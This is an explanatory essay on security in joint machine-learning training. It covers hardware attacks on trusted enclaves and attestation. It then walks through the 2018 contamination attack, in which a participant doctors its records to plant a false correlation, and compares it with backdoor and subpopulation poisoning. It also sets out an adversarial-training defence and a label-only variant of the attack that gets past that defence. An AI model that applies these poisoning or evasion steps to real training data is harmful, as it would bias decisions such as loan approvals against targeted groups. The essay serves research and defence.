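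Fabricked targets the setup of a machine's memory protection during start-up, part of which is done by software that the cloud company controls. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious host could read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation, with a success rate of 100%. The researchers confirmed this on Zen 5, and AMD issued firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, also bypassed attestation by corrupting the same protection during setup.

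An attacker doesn't always need to forge a report either. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connections that carry attestations. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

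### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD usually fix software attacks but regard physical ones as outside the protection they offer. Intel says its newer memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. It does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope.

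AMD has released firmware updates against some physical attacks. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that BadRAM, a forerunner of Battering RAM, tricked AMD processors with less than $10 of equipment. AMD released firmware to counter BadRAM, but De Meulemeester (2026) reports that Battering RAM succeeded despite the latest firmware defences. AMD also released updates for a flaw in its security processor that required physical access to exploit, although it considers the attack out of scope (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026).

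Deterministic encryption is harder to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so current processors will remain vulnerable.

The manufacturers did publish these limits, and Intel cites its own document from 2021. But the attacker in the 2016 design can read, alter and replay anything that leaves the chip, as an interposer does. A program that Ohrimenko and colleagues proved secure against that attacker loses the guarantee when someone moves it unchanged to a newer server.

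How much this matters depends on who has access to the server. For a large cloud company, De Meulemeester and colleagues consider rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. These risks are narrower than an attack that anyone on the internet could carry out. But if one of several competing banks hosts the training, that bank has a motive to attack, plenty of time and physical access to the server.

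### What a forged attestation does to joint training

In the 2016 protocol, each hospital uploads its encrypted dataset and releases the key once the attestation shows that the server is running the agreed program. An impostor with a stolen signing key can produce that attestation on an ordinary computer. The impostor must also get the hospitals to connect to that computer, which is easy for the server's operator. Because every hospital makes the same check before releasing its key, one forgery can expose all of their data.

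The parties might never notice an impostor, because it can train the model as agreed and return it. Data-oblivious code does not protect the records, since the impostor reads them directly.

The hospitals also can no longer be sure that the agreed code ran. The impostor could leave out one hospital's records, omit the noise that provides differential privacy, or give different hospitals different models. It could also skip any checks the program was supposed to make on the hospitals' data.

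One partial remedy is to accept attestations only from approved processors. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are introducing lists of processors in physically secure locations, and checks that a machine belongs to a known cloud. Intel says that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control. A hospital with such a list could reject attestations signed with a key stolen from a machine not on it. It would still have to trust the staff who guard the listed machines, although enclaves were meant to make that trust unnecessary.

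### The case for secure multi-party computation

With MPC, the parties don't have to trust the manufacturer. Each hospital can run its part of the protocol on its own computer, in its own building. An interposer in another hospital's server would reveal only what that hospital could see anyway, and some protocols protect an honest party even if all the others collude. An outsider can't impersonate the whole system by stealing a manufacturer's key, because there isn't one. If the protocol detects deviations, the parties also don't need attestation to establish that the others performed the agreed computation.

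The cost is falling too, and the three-server method of Henzinger and colleagues weakens the argument that cryptography is too slow for real datasets.

However, that method isn't fast for every model. The servers don't need to exchange messages for its main operation, but they generally do for the activation functions in deep networks, at every layer and for every batch. MPC may therefore still be impractical for large networks, while an enclave is usable despite its flaws.

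The fastest MPC systems also depend on their operators not colluding. Two dishonest operators could break the protection by copying files to each other, without an interposer or a stolen key, and nobody else would notice. Protocols that protect a participant even if all the others collude are slower, and in general they can't stop a single participant from halting the computation.

The choice between MPC and trusted processors depends on whether the parties find it easier to rule out collusion or a physical attack. Three competing hospitals that each run a server have good reasons not to share their data. Three servers rented from the same cloud company offer much less protection against collusion, since its staff may have access to all of them. The parties could also run each MPC server in a confidential virtual machine at a different company. An attacker would then have to defeat the hardware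 at more than one site or persuade the operators to do so, but the parties would still have to accept the running time of MPC.

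## The 2018 contamination attack: how one party plants a false correlation

A party can corrupt the joint model through the records it submits, even if nobody attacks the processor and the enclave runs exactly the program the parties agreed on. Hayes and Ohrimenko presented one such attack, the contamination attack, at NeurIPS in 2018. One party alters its own data so that the model learns a false link between an attribute and a label but stays accurate enough for the other parties to adopt it.

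The motivating example is the dishonest bank from the first section, which makes the joint model reject mortgage applicants of a certain race or sex so that it can take them as its own customers. The bank knows the correlation is false, so it can ignore the model's advice on these applicants.

### What the attacker controls

The server works much like the one in the 2016 design. Hayes and Ohrimenko assume that it is honest, so the attacker can influence the model only through the data it sends.

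The attacker may be one party or several that collude. It can't read or change the victim parties' data, and it doesn't need to know anything about them. It doesn't use the model's parameters either, so the attack would work just as well if the model stayed encrypted on the server and only answered queries.

Each party has more influence over the model when fewer parties contribute data. Hayes and Ohrimenko consider small groups of up to about twenty. If ten banks contribute equally, each supplies a tenth of the training set, whereas each of the thousands of email users training a model together supplies a tiny part of the data and has little influence on the result.

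### The model release policy

Each party sends a validation set as well as its training data. The server uses both to decide which model the party receives.

1. It trains the multi-party model on the training data of all parties.
2. It trains a local model for each party on that party's training data alone.
3. It measures the error of both models on the party's own validation set.
4. It gives the party the multi-party model if that model has the lower error. Otherwise, including when the errors are equal, the party gets its local model.

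This rule gives the parties a reason to send useful data. If one of them sent junk to ruin the joint model, the model would fail the comparison and the others would keep their local models. The attacker therefore has to corrupt the joint model without making it worse overall than the victims' local models.

That leaves a lot of room, because the server compares average errors. Suppose a bank's local model gets 250 of 1,000 validation records wrong and an honest joint model gets 200 wrong. If 100 of the records belong to single men and the attack causes 12 additional errors among them, the joint model gets 212 wrong and still wins easily. In general, a contaminated model passes if

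g · d < G,

where g is the group's share of the validation set, d is the increase in the error rate within the group, and G is the improvement that honest pooling would have brought. The formula assumes that the attack does no damage outside the group. In the example, g · d is 0.012 and G is 0.05. The smaller the targeted group, the more easily the damage disappears in the average.

A reviewer of Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper asked how the policy affects the attacker. It probably affects the attacker very little. A local model trained on doctored records should do badly on an honest validation set, so the attacker would normally receive the multi-party model too. Even if it didn't, it could still train a local model on its original records.

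### Doctoring the records

The attacker chooses one or more attribute values, a label to link them to, and a budget b, the number of records it is prepared to alter before detection becomes likely. It first alters records that already have the chosen label, changing only their attributes. If any budget is left, it changes both the attributes and the label of records with other labels.

In this example with five customers, the attacker has a budget of three and wants the model to associate single men with default.

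| Customer | Original record | Doctored record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Married woman, repaid | Single man, defaulted |
| 2 | Married man, defaulted | Single man, defaulted |
| 3 | Single woman, repaid | Unchanged |
| 4 | Single man, repaid | Unchanged |
| 5 | Married woman, defaulted | Single man, defaulted |

Customers 2 and 5 had defaulted, so the procedure alters them first and keeps their labels. It uses the rest of the budget on customer 1. The original file contained one single man, who had repaid. The doctored file contains four single men, three of them labeled as defaulters, and no other defaulters. The other columns, such as payment history, are unchanged.

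If the attacker starts with the defaulters and the budget doesn't exceed their number, the share of defaults in the file stays the same, so a check of the labels alone would find nothing.

However, the procedure is not very efficient. A single man who really defaulted counts toward the budget, although his record needs no change. The procedure also gives no priority to customer 4, whose record contradicts the false link. An attacker who altered such records first could probably achieve more with the same budget.

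With text data, the attacker adds a word instead of replacing an attribute. For instance, to make a model associate computers with baseball, it inserts the word "Computer" into posts and labels them as baseball posts.

### How false records change predictions

The honest parties' data weakens the attack because it also contains single men, most of whom repaid. Suppose the honest banks hold records of 1,800 single men, of whom 360, or 20%, defaulted. If the attacker adds 1,000 invented records of single men who defaulted, the training set has 2,800 single men, of whom 1,360, or 49%, defaulted.

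A model that used only sex and marital status would still predict that all unmarried men repay, since just under half of them default in the training data. With about 100 more false records, it would predict that they all default. A real model also uses payment history, age and other attributes, so its predictions change more gradually. The attack should first affect customers whose other attributes already make them borderline, while the model may still predict that an unmarried man with an excellent record will repay.

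### Contamination accuracy

Hayes and Ohrimenko measure the strength of the attack by its contamination accuracy. For a dataset X, a targeted attribute value a and the attacker's label l, this is

|{x ∈ X : x has a, and the model assigns l to x}| / |{x ∈ X : x has a}|.

If the attacker targets several attributes, such as "single" and "male", only records with all of them count toward contamination accuracy. In a validation set with 1,500 single men, a model that predicts default for 345 of them has a contamination accuracy of 23%. If a model trained without the attack predicts default for 165 of them, or 11%, the attack has added 180 predictions of default.

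The formula doesn't use the true labels. Some single men do default, so contamination accuracy isn't zero even without an attack, and only the increase is evidence of one. The increase doesn't show how many of the new predictions are wrong. If 90 of those 180 men would have defaulted, the model would have corrected 90 errors and made 90 new ones, and its error rate for single men would be the same as before.

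In the bank example, the dishonest bank gains only from rejected customers who would have repaid. Contamination accuracy also counts those who would not have repaid, so it overstates the bank's gain. One reviewer called the measure interesting but wanted a better justification for it.

### The experiments

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the attack on three public datasets and divided each training set equally among ten parties, with at most one attacker.

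**Credit Card** has customers' age, sex, education, marital status and payment history, and the model predicts whether they will default. The attacker tries to link single men to default. This is the closest of the three to the bank example.

The **Adult** dataset contains personal details such as age, occupation and race. Researchers normally use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Hayes and Ohrimenko wanted a task with more than two labels, so they had the model predict one of four levels of education instead. The attacker tries to link the race attribute "Black" to the lowest level.

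**News20** is a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics. In separate experiments, the attacker tries to make the model classify posts containing the word "Computer" or "BMW" as posts about baseball.

Credit Card and Adult each have 20,000 training records, or 2,000 per party, and 10,000 validation records. News20 has 10,747 training posts, about 1,075 per party, and 7,125 validation posts. The model for Credit Card and Adult was a neural network with hidden layers of 2,000 and 500 neurons. The model for News20 was a convolutional network, which detects informative short sequences of words. Hayes and Ohrimenko repeated each experiment 50 times, dividing the data at random each time, and averaged the results.

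The table shows contamination accuracy with no doctored records and when they make up 5% of the whole training set.

| Dataset | Targeted attribute | Attacker's label | No doctored records | 5% doctored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | "Black" | Low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | "Single" and "male" | Default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | "Computer" | Baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | "BMW" | Baseball | 0% | 38% |

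The multi-party model still had a higher validation accuracy than the local models in all four cases, so every victim would have received it. This held at every share of doctored records tested, up to 10% for Adult and Credit Card and 5% for News20, though the advantage shrank as the share grew. On Adult, linking the same attribute to a different label, high education, gave similar results.

The attack clearly works, but it is weaker on Credit Card, where it resembles the motivating example. There, the model predicted default for 12 more single men in every hundred, about doubling the total, but it still predicted no default for more than three quarters of single men. The effect was strongest on News20, possibly because few honest posts contain the word "BMW", so there is less evidence against the false link. The experiments don't test this explanation.

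### Five per cent of everything is half of one party's data

Hayes and Ohrimenko call the amount of malicious data small, but 5% of the training set is half of the attacker's own dataset, because the attacker owns only a tenth of the data. That is 1,000 of its 2,000 records on Adult and Credit Card, and about 537 of its 1,075 posts on News20. The attacker has to falsify that many to get the results in the table, and at 10% it has to falsify all of its data.

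Anyone who could read a bank's data would probably notice if half of its customers were single men who had defaulted. The other banks can't read it, because joint training keeps each party's data private. They could instead have the enclave run statistical tests on each party's data, but the simple tests that Hayes and Ohrimenko tried had mixed success.

Collusion makes the attack harder to notice. The server pools all the records before training, so it doesn't matter which party a doctored record comes from. Five colluding banks could submit the same 1,000 false records by altering 200 each, a tenth of each bank's data.

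By the same arithmetic, the attack mainly threatens small groups. If n parties contribute equally, a single attacker can corrupt at most 1/n of the training set, even by falsifying all its records. That limit is 5% with twenty parties and 0.1% with a thousand. But a party that contributes much more data than the others can corrupt a larger share, even in a large group.

The release decision was also easier to get right in these experiments than it would be in practice. Because the datasets are small, Hayes and Ohrimenko tested all models on one large validation set, whereas a real party would use its own. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the standard error of the measured error rate is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 validation records and about 1.8 with 500. A party with a small validation set might therefore receive the wrong model by chance when the two models' error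 rates are close.

### How it differs from other poisoning

Researchers usually classify data poisoning by which predictions the attacker wants to change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes the main types roughly as follows, with the contamination attack added here for comparison.

| Attack | Predictions it changes | Must the attacker alter inputs when the model is in use? |
|---|---|---|
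| Availability poisoning | As many as possible | No |
| Targeted poisoning | Those for a few records chosen in advance | No |
| Backdoor poisoning | Those for any input with a particular trigger | Usually |
| Contamination attack | Those for records with an ordinary attribute | No |

Availability poisoning makes the model useless for everyone. NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it because they fall sharply. The release policy would also reveal it, since a party would never receive a joint model with a higher validation error than its local model. The contamination attack avoids both checks by confining most of the damage to one group.

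In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The trained model then gives the attacker's label to any image with that patch and otherwise behaves normally. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker has to get the patch into an image that the victim's model will process. A dishonest bank couldn't easily do this, since it doesn't handle its competitors' loan applications. The contamination attack doesn't require this step, because single men will apply to the other banks anyway.

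*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes semantic backdoors, which are triggered by features already in the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. For example, a model might label every purple car as a bird, or an attacker could make self-driving cars mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) also distinguishes artificial backdoors, which use an added pattern, from semantic ones, which use natural features. By that definition, the contamination attack is a semantic backdoor that the attacker plants through its data alone. The attacker in the 2018 paper has more power, because in federated learning a party trains on its own computer and can submit any update.

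The trigger's frequency in honest data matters more than whether the attacker adds it. No honest training image contains the attacker's patch, so no honest example contradicts the link between patch and label. But many honest records of single men contradict the false link, which may be why contaminating half of a party's data produced contamination accuracies of only 22% to 38%.

The closest relative is the subpopulation attack, which Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced as a new type of poisoning without citing Hayes and Ohrimenko. Their attacker also wants to change the predictions for a natural group of records. They define its success by two quantities:

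target damage = error with poisoning − error without it, for records in the group,

collateral damage = the same difference, for all other records.

A good attack has high target damage and almost no collateral damage. In the basic version, any wrong label counts as a success. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also includes attacks that aim for a particular output, such as the dishonest bank's.

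The two definitions still set different standards. Jagielski and colleagues compare the poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way, whereas the release policy compares it with a local model trained on much less data. A contaminated model may therefore do noticeable collateral damage and still be released to the victims.

### Whether this is more than ordinary poisoning

The published reviews of Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper disagree on how much the attack adds to earlier work. One reviewer thought the idea of planting a malicious correlation in joint training seemed new, but saw it as just one example of what a poisoner might do. The same reviewer noted that the procedure for altering records is not the most general one, and asked whether the attacker could find the best attributes and labels by optimisation. Another asked whether the paper described anything more than a poisoning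 attack.

The attack can reasonably be called ordinary. The attacker changes some attributes and labels in its data before submitting it, which is a simple form of label flipping, a standard poisoning method. The procedure doesn't require several parties, since someone who contributed the same records to a public dataset could plant the same false correlation.

The arguments for the attack's novelty concern its setting. The reviewer who doubted the novelty still found it interesting that the server trains two models and selects one by its validation error, and that the attacker must make sure it selects the corrupted one. A third reviewer suggested emphasising that the attack needs no trigger when the model is in use. Hayes and Ohrimenko similarly argue that their attacker, unlike other poisoners, must also supply useful data.

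The experiments give this last argument little support. The attack procedure doesn't account for the release policy, yet the joint model met the policy even on Adult and Credit Card when all of the attacker's records were false, because the other nine parties supplied enough useful data by themselves. The policy would constrain the attacker if the victims' local models were already nearly as good as the joint one, for instance because each bank had millions of customers. The attacker would then have to balance the strength of the false correlation against the model's accuracy, and the experiments don't cover that case.

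The attack alters data in the same way as ordinary poisoning, but the setting changes who has a reason to attack and who could notice. The attacker is an invited participant who competes with the victims and profits from their mistakes, and the system is designed to keep the attacker's records secret.

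## Adversarial training as a defence, and where its guarantee stops

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple tests that the enclave could run on the parties' data, and found none of them adequate as a general defence against contamination. They then proposed training the joint model alongside a second neural network that predicts which party each record came from. The joint model learns to produce outputs that don't help this network identify the party. The method greatly weakened the attack in their experiments, but the theorem behind it guarantees less than it appears to, and an attacker who changes only labels can get around it.

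### Three simple tests

The release policy checks only a model's average error, so the first test scores the model separately for each label. Hayes and Ohrimenko used precision, the share of records assigned a label that actually have it. A contaminated model assigns low education to people who don't have it, so the precision of that label should fall. On Adult, it fell when doctored records made up 10% of the training set, which meant the attacker had falsified everything it submitted. The signal weakened with fewer doctored records. On News20, which has 20 labels, precision varied too much between labels for the test to be reliable. Even a clear drop doesn't identify the attribute the attacker targeted.

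The second test compares the parties' data directly. For a given attribute, a chi-square test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that two parties would differ at least as much as they do if both drew their records from the same population. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real difference. When the attacker had altered 1% of its own data on Adult, the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.40 whether or not the pair included the attacker, so the test found no evidence of a difference. When the attacker had altered more than 5% of its data, the p-value for pairs that included it was far below 0.05. The paper's appendix states both conclusions backwards, rejecting the hypothesis of no difference when the p-value is high and accepting it when the p-value is low, but this error doesn't affect the p-values.

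A rough calculation gives similar results. Suppose 200 of an honest party's 2,000 records carry the attribute. An attacker that starts with the same data and alters 20 records ends up with about 218 that carry it, because two of the 20 probably did already. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three. After 100 alterations the attacker has about 290, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

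The attacks in the 2018 experiments were much larger than this. Contaminating 5% of the whole training set meant altering half of the attacker's records, so the chi-square test would have exposed the attack on Adult if the honest parties' data were alike. Hayes and Ohrimenko don't rely on the test because they expect parties' data to differ in many real uses. For instance, a bank in a university town has more single customers than a bank in a suburb, and the test can't distinguish this difference from tampering. The test also needs a short list of attributes to check and doesn't work for text, where most words are missing from most posts.

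In the third test, the server trains a model on all but one party's data and measures its accuracy on that party's records. A model trained on honest data should do badly on doctored records. Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference in accuracy between the attacker's records and the victims' when the doctored records amounted to 1% to 8% of "the training set". The paper defines this as the pooled data, in which case 8% would be four fifths of the attacker's records. That is hard to believe for Adult, where an uncontaminated model assigned the low-education label to none of the people with the targeted attribute, and so should get most of the doctored records wrong. The percentages may refer to the attacker's own data instead. The test also takes a lot of computation. With ten parties, the server trains ten more models on nine tenths of the data each, which is nine times the work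 of training the joint model once.

Methods that make a model fair towards a protected group could also remove a planted link. But the defender must know in advance which attribute to protect, and in text any word could be the target.

### A second network that guesses the party

The defence comes from particle physics. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wanted classifiers whose output doesn't depend on conditions that physicists can't control or don't know exactly. Statisticians call such a condition a nuisance parameter, and a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on it a pivot. In one of their examples, a classifier looks for the debris of W bosons in collision data, and the nuisance parameter is pile-up, the overlap of several collisions in one recording. A 2020 review, *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High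 Energy Physics*, credits them with first proposing adversarial networks for this purpose in the field.

Their method trains two networks against each other, a classifier and an adversary. The adversary receives only the classifier's output and learns to predict the nuisance parameter from it. If the output differs depending on pile-up, the adversary can use the difference, which raises the classifier's training loss. Training therefore pushes the classifier to produce output that looks the same with and without pile-up.

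Hayes and Ohrimenko replace the nuisance parameter with the party's identity. The adversary becomes a party predictor, g, which takes the label scores from the joint model, f, and estimates the probability that the record came from each party. The joint model doesn't take the party's identity as an input. The method requires no new information, since the server receives each record from a known party. It also doesn't require identifying the attacker or the attribute and label the attacker has linked.

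Training solves

min over θ_f, max over θ_g of c·L_g − L_f,

where θ_f and θ_g are the parameters of the two networks and

L_f = average of log P(correct label | record),

L_g = average of log P(correct party | output of f).

L_f is higher when the model predicts better, and L_g is higher when the predictor does. The predictor is trained to raise L_g, while the model is trained to raise L_f and lower L_g, so that its predictions are accurate but don't reveal which party the data came from.

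The weight c sets the balance between these two aims. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3 because training converged on all three datasets with this value. This setting puts a lot of weight on hiding the party. If the model's output lets the predictor double the probability it gives to the right party, the model's loss rises as much as if the model's probability for the right label fell to an eighth of its value, because 3·log 2 = log 8.

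The dishonest bank's file is full of single men who defaulted. A model that learns the false link gives high default scores to much of this file and to few of the other banks' records. The predictor should learn that high scores tend to come from one bank, and the penalty should then push the model to drop the link.

The defence has two versions. The first, f′, trains the model to lower the probability that the predictor gives to the correct party. The second, f″, trains the model so that the predictor gives each of the n parties the same probability, 1/n. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hayes and Ohrimenko consider f″ better suited to several colluding attackers. A plausible reason is that f′ rewards any mistake by the predictor, so the model could improve its score by making two colluding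 banks hard to tell apart, even if both were still easy to distinguish from the honest ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Q) is the uncertainty about Q, the party a record came from. H(Q|F) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing F, the model's output. With ten parties of equal size, H(Q) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If H(Q|F) is also 3.3 bits, the output reveals nothing about the party.

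Proposition 1 restates a result by Louppe and colleagues. Suppose that training reaches a solution where the model predicts the labels Y from the records X as well as the data allows, while the predictor can do no better than guess. Then the model is an optimal classifier and its output is independent of the party:

if L_f = −H(Y|X) and L_g = −H(Q), then H(Q|F) = H(Q).

The 2018 paper omits the minus signs from the first two entropies, but they are needed because L_f and L_g are averages of log probabilities. The proposition holds because the solution reaches two limits at once. No classifier can raise L_f above −H(Y|X), and none can push a well-trained predictor's L_g below −H(Q), since the predictor can always guess in proportion to the parties' sizes.

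If honest parties differ in ways that matter for the prediction, no model can be both optimal and independent of the party. The parameter c then sets how much accuracy to give up for independence. Louppe and colleagues add that nobody had proved that the training procedure finds such a model even when one exists. Hayes and Ohrimenko express the same reservation.

Theorem 1 brings in the contamination, which they describe by a variable Z:

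H(Z|Q) = 0 and H(Q|F) = H(Q) together imply H(Z|F) = H(Z).

The first condition means that anyone who knows the party also knows Z, and the conclusion means that the output reveals nothing about Z. This follows because an output that carries no information about the party can't carry information about anything the party alone determines. Hayes and Ohrimenko conclude that the model learns only the trends common to all parties and nothing from the contaminated records.

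This conclusion depends on what Z stands for. If Z marks the individual records that the attacker has doctored, the first condition holds only when the attacker has doctored all of its data. In an attack on 5% of the training set, half of the attacker's records are genuine, so knowing the party still leaves one bit of uncertainty about each of its records. If Z instead marks the dishonest party as a whole, the condition always holds, but the theorem guarantees only that nobody can tell from the model's output whether a record came from that party. The model can meet that requirement and still have learned the false link, provided it applies the link equally to everyone's records.

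### An attack that changes only labels

The following example is not from the published work. Ten banks of equal size each have 1,000 applications from single men, and the nine honest banks rejected 45% of theirs. The tenth bank changes only the labels of the 550 it had accepted, so that all 1,000 appear as rejected, and leaves every attribute as it was. Suppose nothing else in the applications helps to predict the decision.

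| | Single men | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nine honest banks | 9,000 | 4,050 (45%) |
| Dishonest bank | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| All ten banks | 10,000 | 5,050 (50.5%) |

A model trained on honest data would accept single men, since fewer than half of them were rejected, but one trained on the pooled data rejects them. The contamination accuracy rises from 0% to 100%.

The server gets the same model it would have got without the defence. The model computes its output from the attributes alone, and these have the same distribution at all ten banks. Whatever the model has learned, its outputs therefore have the same distribution for the dishonest bank's customers as for everyone else's. The predictor can only guess which bank a customer belongs to, so L_g stays at −H(Q). The penalty is then constant and has no effect on training.

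In this example, the output is still independent of the party (Theorem 1), and the model is still optimal for the pooled data (Proposition 1), but those data include the false labels. Louppe and colleagues point out that their classifier is optimal on average over the nuisance parameter, and not necessarily for each of its values. Averaging is reasonable in physics, where pile-up doesn't determine the labels, but in joint training the average over the parties includes the attacker's false labels.

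The release policy wouldn't necessarily stop this attack either. The error rate among the honest banks' single men rises from 45% to 55%. If single men make up a fifth of all applicants, the overall error rises by two percentage points. The joint model still passes if honest pooling would have reduced the overall error by more than two points.

The attack does have a narrow range. With one dishonest bank in ten, the decision for the whole group changes only if the honest banks reject more than 44.4% of it. Colluding banks can manage with less:

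| Dishonest banks out of ten | Honest rejection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 44.4% |
| 2 | above 37.5% |
| 3 | above 28.6% |
| 4 | above 16.7% |

When the honest rate is below these thresholds, the false labels still raise every single man's estimated risk. A real model also uses payment history and other attributes, so applicants already close to the limit would be the first to lose their loans.

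A neural network might give the predictor some signal even here. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) notes that modern models have been shown to memorise information about their training data. If the model memorised individual doctored records, it would give the dishonest bank's single men higher rejection scores than other banks' single men, and the predictor could detect the gap. The penalty would then discourage this memorising. But the model can close the gap by giving all single men the pooled rate of 50.5%, which is what the attacker wants.

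The predictor misses the attack because it isn't given the labels. Louppe and colleagues also describe a stricter version of their method that requires the output to be independent of the nuisance parameter among records with the same label. With the party as the nuisance parameter, this version would respond to the attack in the example. Among rejected applicants, single men are more common at the dishonest bank than elsewhere, so a model that scores them differently from other applicants helps the predictor identify the bank. The model could prevent this only by ignoring the attribute, even if the honest data supported a real difference. Hayes and Ohrimenko used the version without this condition.

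Comparing rejection rates for single men would also expose the tenth bank, since 100% is far above 45%. But the server would have to check that group in particular, and data with many attributes contains a great many groups to compare.

### What invariance leaves open

Research on domain adaptation has found the same gap. In domain adaptation, a model is trained on labelled data from one source and used on unlabelled data from another, such as scanned digits and then photographs of house numbers. A popular method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), works much like the defence. A discriminator predicts which source an example came from, and the model is trained to produce an internal representation that makes this prediction fail.

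*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved that a model can defeat the discriminator and predict the first source well, yet still fail on the second. In its counterexample, the first source's inputs lie between −1 and 0 and the second's between 1 and 2. The model adds 1 to the first source's inputs and subtracts 1 from the second's, so both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the upper half of that range has label 1 in the first source, and the lower half does in the second. Any rule that labels a point correctly for one source labels it wrongly for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

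Their upper bound on the error shows what is missing:

error on source 2 ≤ error on source 1 + distance between the inputs + disagreement between the labels.

The adversary affects only the second term. In the bank example this term is already zero, because the applicants look alike at every bank. The third term is large, because the dishonest bank's rejection rate for single men is 55 percentage points above that of the honest banks.

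Even when every party is honest, forcing their data to look alike can make the model worse for all of them. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose that 10% of one bank's customers default and 30% of another's. A model whose output was fully independent of the bank would predict default for the same share of customers at both, so its error rates at the two banks would add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever that share was. In general, the bound on the combined error grows with the difference between the sources' label rates. In experiments with three collections of digits, accuracy on the second source rose quickly in the first few rounds of training and then slowly declined, although accuracy on the first kept improving.

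### What the experiments found

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the defence with one attacker among ten parties. Doctored records made up 10% of the training set for Adult and Credit Card and 5% for News20. The party predictor had the same structure as the joint model, except for the sizes of its first and last layers, and training used the same number of passes over the data as before.

On all three datasets, the defended model had much lower contamination accuracy than the undefended joint model. It also had higher validation accuracy than both the undefended model and the victims' local models, so the victims would still have received it. On Adult, contamination accuracy stayed close to that of a local model trained on one victim's honest data, whatever share of the records the attacker doctored. The result was similar when the attacker linked the attribute to high education instead of low.

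These are good results against the attack tested, which is also the attack the predictor can detect most easily. Because the 2018 procedure changes attributes, it fills the attacker's file with kinds of people who are rare in the other files. At 10%, every record the attacker submitted had the targeted attribute. An attacker who changes only labels instead relabels the records that contradict the false link. The 2018 procedure gives those records no priority.

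The experiments also covered up to nine colluding parties out of ten on Adult, using f″. The defence still reduced contamination accuracy when seven of the ten were corrupt. However, the total number of doctored records stayed fixed at 5% or 10% of the training set, so adding corrupt parties did not add false data. At 5%, seven parties share 1,000 doctored records, about 143 each, or 7% of each party's data. If seven parties falsified all their data, 70% of the training set would be false, far more than the experiments covered.

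Hayes and Ohrimenko needed a more artificial setting for the collusion tests on News20, because results varied widely between random divisions of the posts. They inserted a made-up word into the posts, reduced the number of parties to five, and put the word into half of the validation posts to measure its effect.

Another experiment measured the defence's drawbacks when honest parties have different data. The Adult dataset was divided by occupation into nine parties of roughly equal size, with no attacker, and the model was trained with and without the defence. A new network was then trained to identify the party from the model's output.

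| Training | Validation accuracy | Party identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 71.5% | 64.2% |
| With the defence | 70.9% | 19.3% |
| Random guess | – | 11.1% |

The defence reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, partly because the model's output was still not fully independent of the party: 19.3% is well above chance. The theorem's lower bound assumes full independence, so the small loss does not contradict it, even though the model predicts education, which tends to differ between occupations.

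### Hiding which party a record came from

The same experiment tests a second benefit, party-level membership privacy. An outsider who holds a patient's record may want to know which hospital supplied it, because being treated at a cancer clinic or a psychiatric hospital reveals something about the patient. If the model's output is independent of the party, nobody can use it to identify the hospital.

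The fall from 64.2% to 19.3% is a substantial improvement, but the figures are averages over the training records, so a few unusual records might still be easy to trace. In this experiment, someone who holds a whole record can also identify the party from the occupation alone, and no change to the model can prevent that.

Researchers in federated learning later studied the same question under the name source inference. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) presents it as a gap in earlier work, which had tested whether a record was in the training data but not which client owned it. Hayes and Ohrimenko had measured this three years earlier, for training on a central server. In *Source Inference Attacks* (2023), the attacker is the server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn which client owns a record. A survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026),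 lists source inference separately from membership inference.

Protecting the output is not enough in federated learning, because the server can analyse each client's updates. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) studies a related risk in vehicle networks, where the server tries to identify which client sent an update. An enclave that trains on pooled data avoids this exposure, since no party or operator sees any updates.

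### An attacker who knows about the defence

The most important objection to the experiments, raised in one of the published reviews of Hayes and Ohrimenko's paper, is that the attacker doesn't know about the defence and doesn't try to evade it. This is unrealistic in joint training, because a dishonest bank would have reviewed the training code and would know which defence it faced.

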